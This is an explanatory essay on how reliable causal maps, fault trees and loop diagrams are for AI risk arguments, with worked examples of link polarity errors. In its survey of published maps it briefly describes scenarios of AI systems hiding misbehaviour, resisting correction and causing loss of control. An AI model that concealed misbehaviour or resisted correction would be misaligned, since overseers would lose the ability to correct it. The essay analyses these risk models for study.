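# How reliable are causal maps of AI risk arguments?

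## What a causal map is and what it would mean for one to be reliable

A causal map is a diagram in which boxes stand for factors or events and arrows show how they influence one another. Public health officials, engineers and ecologists use such maps to think about systems with many interacting parts, and researchers and campaigners now draw them to show how advanced AI could lead to catastrophe. The maps are appealing partly because an argument about AI risk can have a dozen steps, and seeing them all on one page lets a reader point to the step they doubt. It is less clear whether a map helps the reader reason better about the steps, and this probably depends on the kind of diagram.

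In *Systems Mapping*, a handbook on seven mapping methods, Barbrook-Johnson and Penn (2022) use "map" and "model" interchangeably and call a model a purposeful simplification of some part of reality. By that definition, every map leaves things out, so a missing box is a flaw only if it matters for the map's purpose.

### Boxes, arrows, signs and loops

A causal map with only boxes and arrows is qualitative. It shows the existence or direction of an influence but not its size. For example, an arrow from "safety testing" to "flawed systems" doesn't show whether an extra month of testing would catch nearly every flaw or hardly any.

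Many maps add a plus or minus sign to each arrow, called its link polarity. *A system dynamics glossary* (Ford, 2019) gives the usual definition, in which a plus means that the affected variable moves in the same direction as the variable driving it, and a minus means that it moves in the opposite direction. (System dynamics is the study of how feedback and accumulation make things change over time, mostly through computer simulation.) This definition is flawed when quantities accumulate, but it works for many arrows. The definition also requires each box to name something that can rise or fall, such as "strictness of regulation" instead of "regulation", which is too vague to take a sign.

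Some arrows can't be given a single sign. Competition between AI developers shortens safety testing if each firm is hurrying to release first, and lengthens it if customers leave firms whose products fail. John Sterman, who directs MIT's System Dynamics Group, gives a similar example in The Systems Thinker's *Fine-Tuning Your Causal Loop Diagrams*. A higher price can raise or lower a company's revenue, because it brings in more per sale but puts off buyers. He advises drawing the two pathways separately, each with its own sign. A single signed arrow from competition to testing would hide a disagreement that people may well want to discuss.

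A chain of arrows that returns to its starting point forms a loop. A reinforcing loop amplifies a change, and a balancing loop counteracts it. Ford tells them apart by multiplying the signs around the loop, so an even number of minuses makes it reinforcing and an odd number makes it balancing. Sterman thinks it is safer to imagine a small change in one box and follow it around the loop, because people often mislabel a link or miscount.

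Published teaching material can misclassify feedback loops. *Causal loop diagrams*, an online tutorial from the Open University, marks a link "s" if the two variables change in the same direction and "o" if they change in opposite directions. It says a loop is reinforcing if its letters are all the same and balancing if it contains both. This rule fails for a race between AI developers in which more competitive pressure leads to less testing (o), less testing leads to faster releases (o), and faster releases put more pressure on rivals (s). The two "o" links cancel out, so more pressure leads to still more pressure and the loop is reinforcing. Because the loop contains both letters, a student following the tutorial would label it balancing, or self-correcting.

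### One argument drawn three ways

The main kinds of diagram differ in what they can hold, and the easiest way to see this is to put the same argument into several of them. Here is a simplified one:

> Competition between AI developers shortens safety testing. Flawed systems then come into use, and incidents follow. The incidents bring regulation, and regulation slows releases.

In an argument map, the boxes contain claims, and each link means that one claim supports or opposes another. Davies, Barnett and van Gelder, in *Using Computer-Aided Argument Mapping to Teach Reasoning*, describe it as a way to make the logical structure of an argument explicit. The example passage tells a causal story without arguing for anything in particular, so anyone mapping it this way first has to pick a conclusion, such as "competition will end in slower releases" or "governments should regulate before the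 first incidents". If they pick the first, the statements in the passage go underneath it as premises that support it only together, because without "incidents bring regulation" the others give no reason to expect regulation.

There is no settled convention for drawing that dependence. Textbooks of informal logic typically give each independent premise its own arrow to the conclusion. Woods (2011), in *Diagramming Objections to Independent Premises*, argues that readers can confuse such diagrams with other kinds, and proposes a single arrow instead. The choice matters for the example because a reader who thought its premises were independent could reject one and assume the rest still supported the conclusion.

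An argument map can include evidence and objections, such as the claim that firms with a reputation to lose test for longer. It cannot show amounts or timing well, and it cannot show feedback, because a chain of support that returned to its starting point would be circular reasoning. A tidy map can still contain an unsound argument because, as Davies and colleagues point out, mapping software does not check validity.

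A fault tree starts from the other end. The analyst names one unwanted event, the top event, and works backwards through the combinations of events that could produce it. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) sets out the method for spacecraft. Two sorts of junction, or "gate", do most of the work: an AND gate, where every input must occur, and an OR gate, where one is enough. For the example, the top event could be "an AI system in public use causes a serious incident". Below it an AND gate joins "the developer released the system with a dangerous flaw" and "something in ordinary use set the flaw off". The release of a flawed system then has an OR gate of its own, with three inputs:

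- testing was too brief to find the flaw;
- the tests could not have found it at any length;
- the developer found it and released the system anyway.

Engineers use such a tree to find its minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of basic events that bring about the top event. This tree has three, each pairing one kind of release failure with the trigger. Competition most obviously belongs under the first kind, brief testing, so the tree shows that longer testing would leave two routes open, which the original passage doesn't mention. The tree can't show how much of the danger comes from each route until someone adds probabilities.

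The fault tree gains this clarity by leaving out the second half of the argument. Its events either happen or do not, so it can show testing as too short but not as somewhat shorter. It also cannot represent feedback. An analyst could add "the regulator failed to block the release" as an input, but NASA tells analysts to cut loops by tracing such a failure only to causes inside the system concerned. The tree could therefore trace the regulator's failure to a lack of staff, but not to there having been too few incidents to prompt anyone to strengthen it, which is the connection the argument makes. The handbook also states that a tree covers only the faults its analyst judges realistic.

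The third version is a causal loop diagram, a causal map with signed arrows in which chains of influence may return to their start. The example becomes six links:

- competitive pressure → length of safety testing (−)
- length of safety testing → flawed systems in use (−)
- flawed systems in use → incidents (+)
- incidents → strictness of regulation (+)
- strictness of regulation → pace of releases (−)
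- pace of releases → flawed systems in use (+)

The last link is not in the passage, so the person drawing the map has to add it to close the loop. It is plausible, but the writer may have meant only that regulation would be a nuisance to developers. With the link added, only one of the loop's four links is negative, so the loop is balancing, which means that more flawed systems eventually lead to fewer.

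That sounds reassuring, perhaps more so than it should, because the loop would look the same whether regulation took six months or fifteen years. Causal loop diagrams can mark a delay with two short strokes across an arrow, but the strokes don't show how long the delay is. The diagram also leaves out the fault tree's logic. Two arrows enter "flawed systems in use", but nothing shows whether brief testing and fast releases are both needed or either is enough.

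Two other kinds of diagram require numbers. In a Bayesian belief network, each box has a table of probabilities that depend on the boxes pointing into it, so an analyst can calculate how likely a flawed release is if testing is brief. Barbrook-Johnson and Penn describe these networks as strictly acyclic, meaning that no chain of arrows may return to its start. Analysts usually get around this restriction by giving each period its own boxes, so that an arrow can run from incidents this year to regulation next year.

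A stock-and-flow diagram separates quantities that build up or drain, the stocks, from the rates that fill or empty them, the flows. In the example, "flawed systems in use" is a stock. Releases fill it, while withdrawals and repairs drain it:

flawed systems next month = flawed systems now + flawed releases − withdrawals and repairs

If ten flawed systems arrive each month and developers withdraw or repair two, the stock grows by eight a month. If regulation then halves arrivals to five, the stock still grows by three a month, though a reader of the causal loop diagram could easily have expected it to fall. With equations for every flow, a computer can run the model forward and show amounts and timing, which none of the three drawings above can do. But someone has to supply a figure for every rate, and for AI risk many of those figures would be guesses.

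### What an arrow can mean

These diagrams look alike, so a reader can easily assume that an arrow means the same thing in each. Even within a fault tree, the lines have different meanings. NASA notes that the inputs to an OR gate restate the event above them in more specific terms, whereas the inputs to an AND gate jointly cause it. Under an OR gate, for example, "Testing was too brief to find the flaw" is one way for a flawed release to happen, rather than a separate event that causes it.

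An unlabeled arrow from "brief testing" to "flawed systems in use" could mean "causes" or "is evidence for". If it means "causes", a rule requiring longer tests should reduce the number of flawed systems. That doesn't follow if it means "is evidence for", because careless management might produce both brief testing and bad engineering. Brief testing would then be a useful warning sign to an insurer, but requiring longer tests might change very little. Sterman's example of confusing the two is an arrow from ice-cream sales to murders. Both rise in hot weather, so banning ice cream wouldn't prevent murders.

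An effect can also be evidence of its cause. Imagine that 60 of every 100 AI systems get brief testing and 40 get thorough testing, and that 30% of the first group and 10% of the second have a serious flaw. Then 18 of the flawed systems had brief testing and 4 had thorough testing. Someone who knows only that a system is flawed should raise the probability that its testing was brief from 60% to 18 in 22, or about 82%. The flaw is good evidence of brief testing but did not cause it. An argument map would therefore have a link from the flaw to the testing, while a causal map would have an arrow from the testing to the flaw.

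In the same invented figures, brief testing triples the chance of a flaw, yet 70% of the briefly tested systems have no flaw. An arrow that means "makes more likely" can therefore be correct even if one system is released without incident after a rushed test, and a single rushed test is not enough to predict an incident.

Lastly, an arrow may mean "adds to". Each careless release adds to the flawed systems already in use, and longer testing from now on would mean fewer are added but wouldn't remove the existing ones. Richardson, in *Problems in Causal Loop Diagrams Revisited*, objects to labelling arrows "s" (same direction) and "o" (opposite direction) because an inflow keeps raising a stock even while the inflow itself is falling. Someone who reads "adds to" as "moves in the same direction as" will expect a problem to shrink when it is only growing more slowly.

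### Four tests of reliability

Whether a causal map is reliable depends on what it is used for. Ford defines a model's validity as its suitability for a particular purpose, and people want at least four different things from a map of an AI risk argument.

1. Fidelity: does the map say what the argument says? Someone who had only the map should be able to write the argument back out, with the same claims and the same "ands" and "ors".
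2. Reading: do readers draw correct conclusions from it? Researchers can test this by giving people a map and asking questions that have known answers.
3. Omission: does it hide what it omits? A map passes if its readers can tell where its author stopped, and fails if they take an unexamined possibility for one that the author ruled out.
4. Decision: do people who use the map judge or decide better than people who had the same information in another form?

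Fidelity is the easiest to check, as long as the author records the source of each arrow. Authors may not do this. *Strengthening a weak link*, a review of 72 articles containing causal loop diagrams, measured transparency partly by whether each article identified these sources. Omission is harder to check, because readers can hardly report on what they never saw.

A map can do well on one of these and badly on another. The standard example is the UK government's 2007 map of the causes of obesity, a very large causal loop diagram. Barbrook-Johnson and Penn call it successful and influential by most measures, but add that critics often hold it up as a "horrendogram", a picture that makes its problem look overwhelming. Its size lets it include so much but also makes it hard to read. Its influence doesn't show that it passes the decision test, since a map can influence many people without improving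 their decisions. The six-link diagram of AI competition, by contrast, is easy to follow but omits the fact that developers sometimes release systems they know to be flawed.

Experts who disagree about causal loop diagrams may partly be applying different tests. Schaffernicht (2007), in *Causality and diagrams for system dynamics*, objects that a reader cannot run such a diagram to see what behaviour it implies, and concludes that only experienced modellers should use them and that teachers should drop them. Barbrook-Johnson and Penn encourage beginners to start drawing with pen and paper, although they too warn that many people misunderstand the loops or skip over them. They largely value the exercise of bringing people's assumptions into the open. They say that making a related kind of diagram, which charts how a programme is meant to achieve its aims, is as valuable as the finished picture.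 If they are right, drawing a diagram could improve a group's judgement even when no outsider should rely on the result.

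## The maps that have been drawn of AI risk

Individual researchers or small teams drew most maps of AI risk, some in their spare time. They wanted to spell out how AI could lead to catastrophe or find out where they and their colleagues disagreed. Only some of these maps are causal. Others show which beliefs are relevant to which others, or sort possible futures into groups.

### Hypotheses and "soft relations"

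People who work on alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to reliably do what its overseer intends, disagree about how hard it is. In *Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment*, Cottier and Shah (2019) drew a map to lay out the cruxes of these disagreements. A crux is a claim that would change your conclusion if you changed your mind about it. A larger project later built on their map.

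Most of the boxes they discuss hold questions, with arrows marked Yes, No or Defer leading on from them. Others hold disaster scenarios or approaches to research. One question is whether the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can match any human at almost every economically relevant mental task, will behave like a single agent pursuing goals. Someone who answers Yes has more reason to fear a superintelligence that resists correction and to demand something close to a proof of safety, while someone who answers No might be content to fix problems as they come up.

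Cottier and Shah describe the arrows in their map as "flows of evidence or soft relations", which is a broad description. One box, for example, is about whether current machine learning techniques will scale up to AGI. They point out that the more workable approaches people come up with, the more evidence there is that the techniques will scale, and they call this a feedback loop. But the loop is in people's reasons for belief, since finding an approach should make them more confident that the techniques will scale and probably does little to change whether they will.

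A few months after the map came out, a reader asked why an arrow ran from the box about agent-like AI to the box about AI systems outcompeting humans economically. The reader thought it should point instead to the box about failing to make an AI behave as intended. Cottier replied that he hadn't written down the reason in detail and "can't be certain of the original reason". He then offered a new reason, that AI systems that outcompete humans are in some sense working against them, and that pursuing goals enables this or makes it worse.

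That explanation is causal, but the arrow would look the same if he had originally meant only that agent-like AI is a sign that such competition is coming. The map fails the fidelity test here because its author couldn't be certain why he had drawn the arrow. Storing a sentence of explanation with each arrow would have solved the problem.

Cottier granted that the reader's alternative arrow might make sense, but thought the connection was too weak to fit the diagram's "clutter budget". Some such limit is necessary because every extra arrow makes the others harder to follow. But it also means that readers can't tell whether a missing arrow indicates no connection, a weak one, or one that nobody thought of.

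In October 2021 another reader had the same problem while rebuilding the map in software for belief networks. The box on whether machine learning scales to AGI had no arrow to "Many powerful AIs", which the reader thought it obviously should have. There was also no arrow from a future of many specialised AI services to the box about using feedback to correct course, although better tools ought to help with that. The reader suspected that Google Drawings, which the makers had used, had made the map slow to revise and check, but could not tell whether they had left the arrows out by mistake or on purpose. A list of the arrows they had considered and rejected would have answered that without taking up room on the diagram.

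Cottier and Shah deliberately left out premises that seemed uncontroversial among AI safety researchers, such as the claim that a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal. This makes sense for a map of disagreements among these researchers, but an outsider who doubts that premise won't find it there. A commenter also noticed that the map was almost entirely technical and had no box for whether AI developers will be careful of their own accord. Cottier agreed that this was probably a crux.

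### Arrows that carry information

The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project, which Cottier joined, set out in 2021 to extend this map and turn it into a model that could take probabilities. Its summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), describes an extensive literature review and discussions with experts. The team hoped that gathering scattered debates into one model would make the debates better, and that the model might also help with planning and decisions. (Others have since continued the effort to attach numbers, including Meyer (2025), in *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*, who uses language models to turn written arguments into networks.)

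The boxes hold hypotheses and uncertain quantities, which the team grouped into modules on subjects such as the speed of AI progress. Small squares stand for AND, OR and NOT. An arrow from one box to another means that information about the first changes the probability estimate for the second. The team says the map is not a causal model "per se". Some arrows follow causes, but only where that helps with the estimate.

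Readers can easily miss that warning, and doing so can reverse the advice they take from the map. Suppose that AI has 100 uses, 20 of them dangerous. Governments tend to regulate after incidents, so strict rules cover 15 of the 20 dangerous uses and only 8 of the other 80. Someone who learns only that a use is under strict rules should then raise the probability that it is dangerous from 20% to 15 in 23, or about 65%. But the rules themselves presumably reduce the danger, because they make developers test more. A reader who took the evidential arrow for a causal one would expect AI to become safer if governments repealed the rules.

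To choose a policy, a reader has to check that every arrow between the policy and the outcome is causal, but causal and evidential arrows look the same in this project's map.

The map is also acyclic, so it cannot directly represent the regulation loop from the example of AI competition (flawed systems → incidents → regulation → releases → flawed systems). Anyone adding this argument would have to alter it in one of several ways.

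Mapmakers could remove the loop by cutting an arrow. If they cut the link from releases to flawed systems, the map shows that incidents lead to regulation but not that regulation prevents incidents. If they cut the link from incidents to regulation, it shows that regulation prevents flaws but not what causes regulation. The usual workaround is to draw a separate box for each factor in each year. This keeps the whole argument, but following the loop's four factors for ten years takes 40 boxes.

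The project handled a similar problem, the correction of a misbehaving AI system, differently, by reducing the process to a single question. *Modeling failure modes of high level machine intelligence*, a post in the project's series, describes a module called "Correct course as we go". The arrows into it come from questions such as whether the AI will accept correction, whether it will hide its misbehaviour, and how quickly AI is improving at the time. Correction could also succeed if early advanced systems speed up safety research more than AI capabilities. The answer then affects the probability of a misaligned AI, which in this model requires that someone builds highly capable AI, that correction along the way fails, and that nobody has aligned the system in advance.

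Drawn the same way, the regulation loop would become a box such as "regulators correct course in time", with arrows into it from the visibility of incidents, the speed of regulators and the pace of releases. One arrow would lead from the box to catastrophe, and none would lead back.

Anyone who fills in that box has to work through the missing loop in their head. If incidents have a 30% chance each year of producing strong enough rules, the chance of correction is 51% over two years and 83% over five, so the right answer depends heavily on how much time there is, which the box doesn't show. The box also leaves out a second round, in which the rules work, incidents become rare, the public loses interest and governments relax the rules. The project's members admit a similar problem in their treatment of gradual loss of control, where they think their logic is too binary and ignores the possibility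 of recovery. Reducing the loop to one box is still reasonable if all anyone wants is one probability.

### Steps on the way to catastrophe

Michael Aird's diagrams for Convergence Analysis, a research group concerned with catastrophic risks, have causal arrows in the ordinary sense. Each box is a step towards an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. For a dangerous technology, the full sequence is:

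developing hazardous information → spreading it → putting it to use → a harmful event → collapse of civilisation → existential catastrophe

Aird then adds arrows that skip steps. The people who develop a dangerous technology may use it themselves, and controls on publication would not prevent that. An accident during research can cause harm before anyone deliberately uses the technology, for example if an AI system affects the outside world without being deployed. Some disasters could cause extinction without a collapse first, so a plan to help survivors rebuild using seed banks would be useless. Aird warns that ignoring these shortcuts could leave both risk estimates and prevention efforts "fatally misguided".

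Green arrows show where people could intervene to make a step less likely or change how it happens. This is a practical advantage over the maps of hypotheses because a reader can check whether any route to the end avoids all the proposed safeguards.

Aird says he did not design the diagrams to capture, among other things, slow catastrophes, interactions between risks, or feedback loops. His example of feedback, which resembles the regulation loop, is that surviving a catastrophe could make people more cautious about later research. He also expects the diagrams to expose only some disagreements. Two researchers who compare drawings will probably notice a route that one of them overlooked, but their drawings will be identical if they disagree only about how likely each route is.

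A more recent set of diagrams covers six risks separately. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, takes weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, sudden loss of control, gradual loss of control, environmental damage and geopolitical conflict. For each one Chin names a hazard, an event and a consequence, and then draws a flowchart of a particular scenario. In the biological one, a developer releases an AI tool for designing biological agents, and a malicious actor uses it to help design, produce and release a pathogen. Chin calls the work "qualitative causal mapping" and hopes that it will help people find points at which to intervene. (Chin also cites an older diagram, Barrett and Baum's 2016 fault tree of catastrophes from superintelligent AI.)

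The format suits the biological case well but some of the others less well. Environmental harm builds up continuously, so Chin concedes that no single event triggers it. For geopolitical conflict, Chin writes under "event" that almost anything could set it off. Chin takes the scenario for sudden loss of control from a work of fiction, acknowledging that some readers may find the details unrealistic. Chin also points out that each flowchart covers only one of the ways its risk could unfold.

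The more serious difficulty is with feedback. Chin classes gradual loss of control and geopolitical conflict as "non-linear", a label for risks that arise from processes such as feedback loops and cascades. Yet the pathway for gradual loss of control is a one-way sequence: AI becomes capable, its use spreads, workers lose their jobs, and people can no longer afford to live. It could include a loop, since firms whose customers have lost their jobs might automate further to save money, and so put more people out of work.

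Chin compares this risk to the "flash crash" of May 2010, when US share prices plunged and rebounded within half an hour, temporarily erasing almost $1 trillion. Investigators traced the fall to one very large sell order and the selling by high-frequency trading algorithms that followed. Sales that push prices down and set off further sales form a reinforcing loop, which the flowchart doesn't include. Chin took the idea of modelling pathways from Wisakanto and colleagues (2025), who warned in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* that analysts often study each pathway on its own. They suggested network models partly because these could represent feedback loops.

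### Catastrophes that build up through feedback

A map without loops works least well for accumulative catastrophes, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society over time until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts this accumulative risk with decisive risk, the more familiar idea that a superintelligent AI causes extinction or permanent ruin in one abrupt event.

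Kasirzadeh's main illustration is set in 2040, by which time AI has eroded jobs, privacy, computer security and public trust. A cyberattack blacks out power grids on three continents. Financial markets, already unstable, crash, and riots follow. Years of AI-generated disinformation make order harder to restore, and governments busy with crises at home fail to coordinate while regional conflicts grow into wars. She stresses that each problem alone might have been survivable.

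Her diagrams show parts of society as shapes and their effects on one another as links. For decisive risk, she describes the dependencies as mostly one-way, with disruption spreading outwards from a single superintelligence. For accumulative risk, several clusters of problems affect one another. In one of her examples of a self-reinforcing cycle, governments watch their citizens more closely, citizens resist, and governments respond with still more surveillance.

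The pictures overstate the contrast in feedback. Kasirzadeh's decisive scenario also has a reinforcing loop at its centre, in which a superintelligence acquires computing power, becomes more capable, and can then acquire more. The two scenarios seem to have feedback in different places. In the decisive scenario it drives the growth of a single AI system, and in the other it runs among markets, governments and the public. Kasirzadeh's distinction still holds, because it also rests on how many AI systems start the trouble and how abruptly the catastrophe arrives.

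Kasirzadeh's scenario makes an accumulative catastrophe easy to picture, but it doesn't show that the feedback would be strong enough to produce one. In her graph of the two kinds of risk, the accumulative line zigzags upwards to allow for partial recoveries. If the recoveries were a little larger, the line would depict a society that repeatedly gets into trouble and recovers. She considers the objection that such a model is too complex to be useful, and replies that the complexity is realistic and shows what to monitor. She also accepts that the hypothesis needs more validation, and proposes system dynamics simulations as a next step. One such simulation, *Systems dynamics model for pausing AI* (2026), includes a loop in which AI's harms cause public grievance, grievance leads to regulation, and regulation slows AI development.

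Whether a risk appears to involve feedback can depend on how far the map extends. Chin classes environmental damage from AI as linear, with demand for AI leading to data centres, then emissions, then harm. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, describes three feedback loops, including a "Consumption-Reinvestment Loop" that starts from the commercial drive for growth and profit. The two accounts are compatible, because the profits from a data centre may lead someone to build another even though its emissions don't. Chin's map begins with demand for AI, so it leaves out where that demand comes from.

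The boxes in a loop can't stand for single events, because an event can't cause itself. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) writes a cycle as E₁ → E₂ → E₃ → E₁ and explains that the symbols stand for processes that affect one another over time. For instance, a communications failure hinders emergency coordination, which delays repairs and prolongs the failure. The paper adds that feedback may also dampen a disruption, and that the direction and strength of feedback have to be established for each system. Most of the other diagrams would benefit from the same caution.

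### Sorting possible futures

One of the newest maps has no causal arrows at all. Herrington and colleagues, in *We made a map of the doom debate*, built an interactive tree in 2026 at AI Safety Camp, a programme for research projects. They wanted a structure that people with very different views could all accept, and decided that this required every part of it to be a mathematical statement. Each box therefore holds a set of possible worlds, and each branching point divides a set in two. The first division separates worlds in which AI makes a catastrophe more likely (A) from those in which it doesn't (not A):

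P(catastrophe) = P(A) × P(catastrophe | A) + P(not A) × P(catastrophe | not A)

The vertical bar means "given". If someone gives AI-driven worlds a probability of 80%, and thinks catastrophe has a 20% chance in those worlds and a 1% chance in the others, the total probability of catastrophe is 16.2%. Further branches divide these worlds by whether most of the danger comes from one AI or several, whether a single dangerous AI has an internal model of the danger it is causing, and whether it expects that danger to come about. A line between two boxes means only that one set of worlds is part of the other.

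The website can compare two people's answers to look for cruxes. In the makers' example, one person puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% if several AIs are the main danger, and the other puts it at 15%. Adopting the higher figure would raise the first person's overall estimate by 2.2 percentage points. This implies that the first person thinks there is about a 44% chance that several AIs are the main danger, since 2.2 is 44% of the five-point difference.

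The arithmetic is sound, but the tool can locate disagreements only at the branches its makers chose. One commenter's estimate depends mainly on whether governments agree to a strong treaty banning dangerous AI development and on how hard alignment is, and the tree has no branch for either. If this person used the tree, their optimism about a treaty would lower the probabilities they entered elsewhere, such as for a catastrophe caused by several AIs, and the website would show a disagreement about that catastrophe instead of about the treaty. Two commenters also thought that the branches about what the AI knows or expects mattered little to the risk. Herrington replied that any shared structure will have parts that are meaningless to some people and essential to others.

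The makers say building the tree helped them. While dividing up the worlds, they realised they had been assuming that a dangerous AI must want to cause harm. They now consider it much more likely that a powerful and otherwise well-aligned AI could make a disastrous mistake. This fits the view that drawing a diagram can be as useful as having one, though they might have had the same thought while writing an ordinary list.

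### How the maps compare

| Map | Boxes | Causal? | Loops? | Signs on arrows? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cottier and Shah | Questions, scenarios, research approaches | Partly; evidence and looser relations too | Not as a record of change over time | Yes, No or Defer on some arrows |
| MTAIR project | Hypotheses and uncertain quantities | Only where it helps an estimate | No | No, but has NOT boxes |
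| Convergence Analysis | Steps towards catastrophe | Yes | No | No; green arrows for interventions |
| Kasirzadeh | Parts of society and clusters of problems | Yes | Yes, for accumulative risk | No |
| Chin | Hazards, events and harms | Yes | None in the six pathways | No |
| Herrington and colleagues | Sets of possible worlds | No | No | No |

None of these mapmakers reports having people read the map and then answer questions about it. Several asked colleagues for comments or replied to readers online, which is how the forgotten reason for Cottier's arrow came to light. But commenters are few and unusually interested in the subject. Their questions can show that an arrow is confusing, but not how many other people silently misread it.

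The lack of signs matters most for Kasirzadeh's map, because it is the only one in the table with causal loops. Without a plus or minus on each link, a reader can't tell from the drawing whether a loop is reinforcing or balancing, and has to rely on her text. Chin uses the word "polarity" for whether a risk involves one AI agent or several, not for the sign on an arrow.

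## When the sign on an arrow is wrong

If every link in a map like Kasirzadeh's had a plus or minus sign, readers could work out which loops are reinforcing, provided the signs were right and readers understood them. But the usual definition of a sign gives false predictions about anything that accumulates, and some influences are positive in some circumstances and negative in others.

### A falling rate and a rising total

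George Richardson, a system dynamics researcher at the University at Albany, criticised the usual definition in 1976 and again in 1986. He returned to it in 1997 because more and more people were labelling arrows "s" (same direction) and "o" (opposite direction). Richardson uses the example of an epidemic in which, for simplicity, nobody recovers. It has three boxes: sick people, susceptible people (those who can still catch the disease) and the infection rate. Four arrows connect them:

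- susceptible people → infection rate (s)
- sick people → infection rate (s)
- infection rate → sick people (s)
- infection rate → susceptible people (o)

The first two labels are correct, since infections become more common if there are more people to catch the disease or more people to pass it on. In Richardson's model the infection rate is a constant multiplied by both populations. Here is how that works out in an imaginary town of 1,000 people, if the constant is 0.001 per week:

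| Week | Sick at start | Susceptible at start | New infections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 900 | 90 |
| 2 | 190 | 810 | 154 |
| 3 | 344 | 656 | 226 |
| 4 | 570 | 430 | 245 |
| 5 | 815 | 185 | 151 |
| 6 | 966 | 34 | 33 |

For the first four weeks, the other two labels also look correct. The infection rate rises, the number of sick people rises with it, and the number of susceptible people falls. Then the infection rate drops from 245 to 151 to 33. If the labels were correct, the number of sick people would now fall and the number of susceptible people would rise. Instead, the number of sick people keeps rising, to 999 by the end of week 6, and almost no susceptible people are left.

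The labels fail because the infection rate is a flow that drains one stock and fills another:

sick people next week = sick people this week + new infections

The number of sick people therefore goes up only when there are new infections, and it goes up even if there are fewer of them than last week.

The labels still classify the loops correctly. The loop between sick people and infections has two s's and is reinforcing, while the loop through susceptible people has an s and an o and is balancing. But someone who follows the reinforcing loop during the decline will wrongly conclude that falling infections leave fewer people sick, which makes infections fall further. That would require patients to recover, and in this model none do. Infections fall because the disease is running out of people to infect.

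Richardson argues that this problem affects at least one arrow in every complete loop. A feedback loop in a system dynamics model must contain a stock, because otherwise each quantity would depend on its own value at the same instant. Only flows change a stock directly, so at least one arrow in the loop must mean "adds to" or "subtracts from". The labels do no harm in loops drawn without stocks, but he thinks such loops are "at best only a loose story".

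The earlier loop in which competitive pressure between AI developers reinforces itself is of this looser kind. Some of the pressure presumably comes from a rival's accumulated lead, which is a stock. A rival that releases models less often than before may still be extending its lead, so the pressure on its competitors would not ease.

Open-weight models are a clearer case. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers that a model learned in training, for anyone to download. If 1,000 of these models are in circulation, developers release another 100 each month, and a new policy halves that rate, there will be 1,600 in circulation after a year. Developers can't recall copies already downloaded, so the total hardly ever falls, and even a complete ban on new releases would leave about 1,000. A campaigner who read "release rate → models in circulation (s)" literally would wrongly promise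 that the policy will reduce the number of models in circulation.

Three of the six arrows in the earlier diagram of AI competition have the same problem. Two of them lead to flawed systems in use, and the third leads from incidents to regulation. Regulation also builds up, because legislators who pass new rules after a run of incidents are unlikely to repeal half of them when incidents halve.

### Repairing the definition

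One fix comes from a 1981 textbook by Richardson and A. L. Pugh. A plus from A to B means that A adds to B, or that a change in A changes B in the same direction. A minus means that A subtracts from B, or that a change in A changes B in the opposite direction. These definitions work with plus and minus signs but not with letters, because readers would not guess that "s" can stand for "adds to".

The other repair is to read a plus as meaning that if A rises, B ends up higher than it would otherwise have been, and if A falls, B ends up lower. The epidemic example fits this reading, because a fall in the infection rate leaves fewer people sick than if the rate had stayed high.

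Richardson accepts that this definition is correct but has two objections. His first is that most people who use the labels aren't that careful, and he points to the magazine The Systems Thinker, which at the time printed the "same direction" definition in every issue. His second is that the wording hides the real problem, which is that one quantity is a flow and the other a stock. A reader learns that there will be fewer sick people than there would otherwise have been, but not that their number is still rising.

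How serious the second objection is depends on what the reader wants to know. In the open-weight example, the policy leaves 1,600 models in circulation, which is 600 fewer than the 2,200 there would have been without it, but 600 more than at the start. A legislator deciding whether to support the policy needs the first comparison, which is the one this definition uses. Someone planning defences against misuse needs the second, and the sign could easily mislead them.

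The definition is also hard to apply. Schaffernicht, who taught system dynamics to business undergraduates, found that his students strongly preferred the "same direction" version. He showed them a pair of graphs in which the cause rose and the effect fell, and most called the link negative. The correct answer was positive, because the effect was higher than it would have been if the cause had not risen.

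Something similar could happen with AI testing. Suppose a government laboratory can test 50 of the 100 models released in a year. Its budget then rises so that it can test 60, but developers release 150. The share of models tested falls from 50% to 40%, but the link from budget to share tested is still positive, because without the extra money the share would have been 33%. Someone who inferred the sign from the rising budget and the falling share would wrongly conclude that funding the laboratory reduces the share tested.

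For people drawing diagrams, Richardson considers three notations acceptable:

1. Put a plus or minus on every arrow.
2. Put a plus or minus on arrows that add or subtract, preferably with boxes around the stocks they point to, and "s" or "o" on the rest.
3. Draw the stocks and flows explicitly, as tubs and pipes, and use either kind of label on the remaining arrows.

He prefers either the first option, with boxes around the obvious stocks, or the third, depending on the audience. He rules out only labeling every arrow "s" or "o".

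The boxes probably matter more than the choice of symbol. Richardson says the first notation is easy to use because whoever draws or describes the diagram knows which arrows add and which don't. But someone who finds a map of AI risk online may not know, and can't tell from plain plus signs. Ford's glossary, for example, defines plus and minus as "same direction" and "opposite direction", so a reader who learned the signs from it would make the same mistake about the epidemic.

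Despite Richardson's criticism, teaching slides by Kastens and Shipley (2025) still ask students to write "S" on an arrow if the two boxes change in the same direction. *Developing and Field-testing a Rubric for Evaluating Students' Causal Loop Diagrams* (Kastens, Wakeland and Shipley, 2024) explains why they use letters. Science courses usually call loops "positive" and "negative" instead of "reinforcing" and "balancing", so students could confuse a plus on a link with a plus for the whole loop.

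### Signing an arrow while following a fall

Richardson grants that "s" and "o" help prevent a common mistake. Beginners often sign arrows while tracing a change around a loop. When they reach a link where a fall in one quantity makes another rise, some write a plus because the second quantity rises, even though the two are moving in opposite directions.

A wrong sign can also make a balancing loop look reinforcing. In the last step of the regulation loop, slower releases bring fewer flawed systems into use. A beginner may hear "fewer" and mistakenly put a minus on that arrow, which gives the loop two minuses instead of one. The loop then appears reinforcing, and the map implies that regulation makes AI more dangerous.

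A single wrong sign always turns a reinforcing loop into a balancing one or the reverse, whereas two wrong signs in the same loop cancel out. If each sign has a probability *p* of being wrong, independently of the others, then the chance of misclassifying a loop with *n* arrows is

(1 − (1 − 2*p*)ⁿ) / 2

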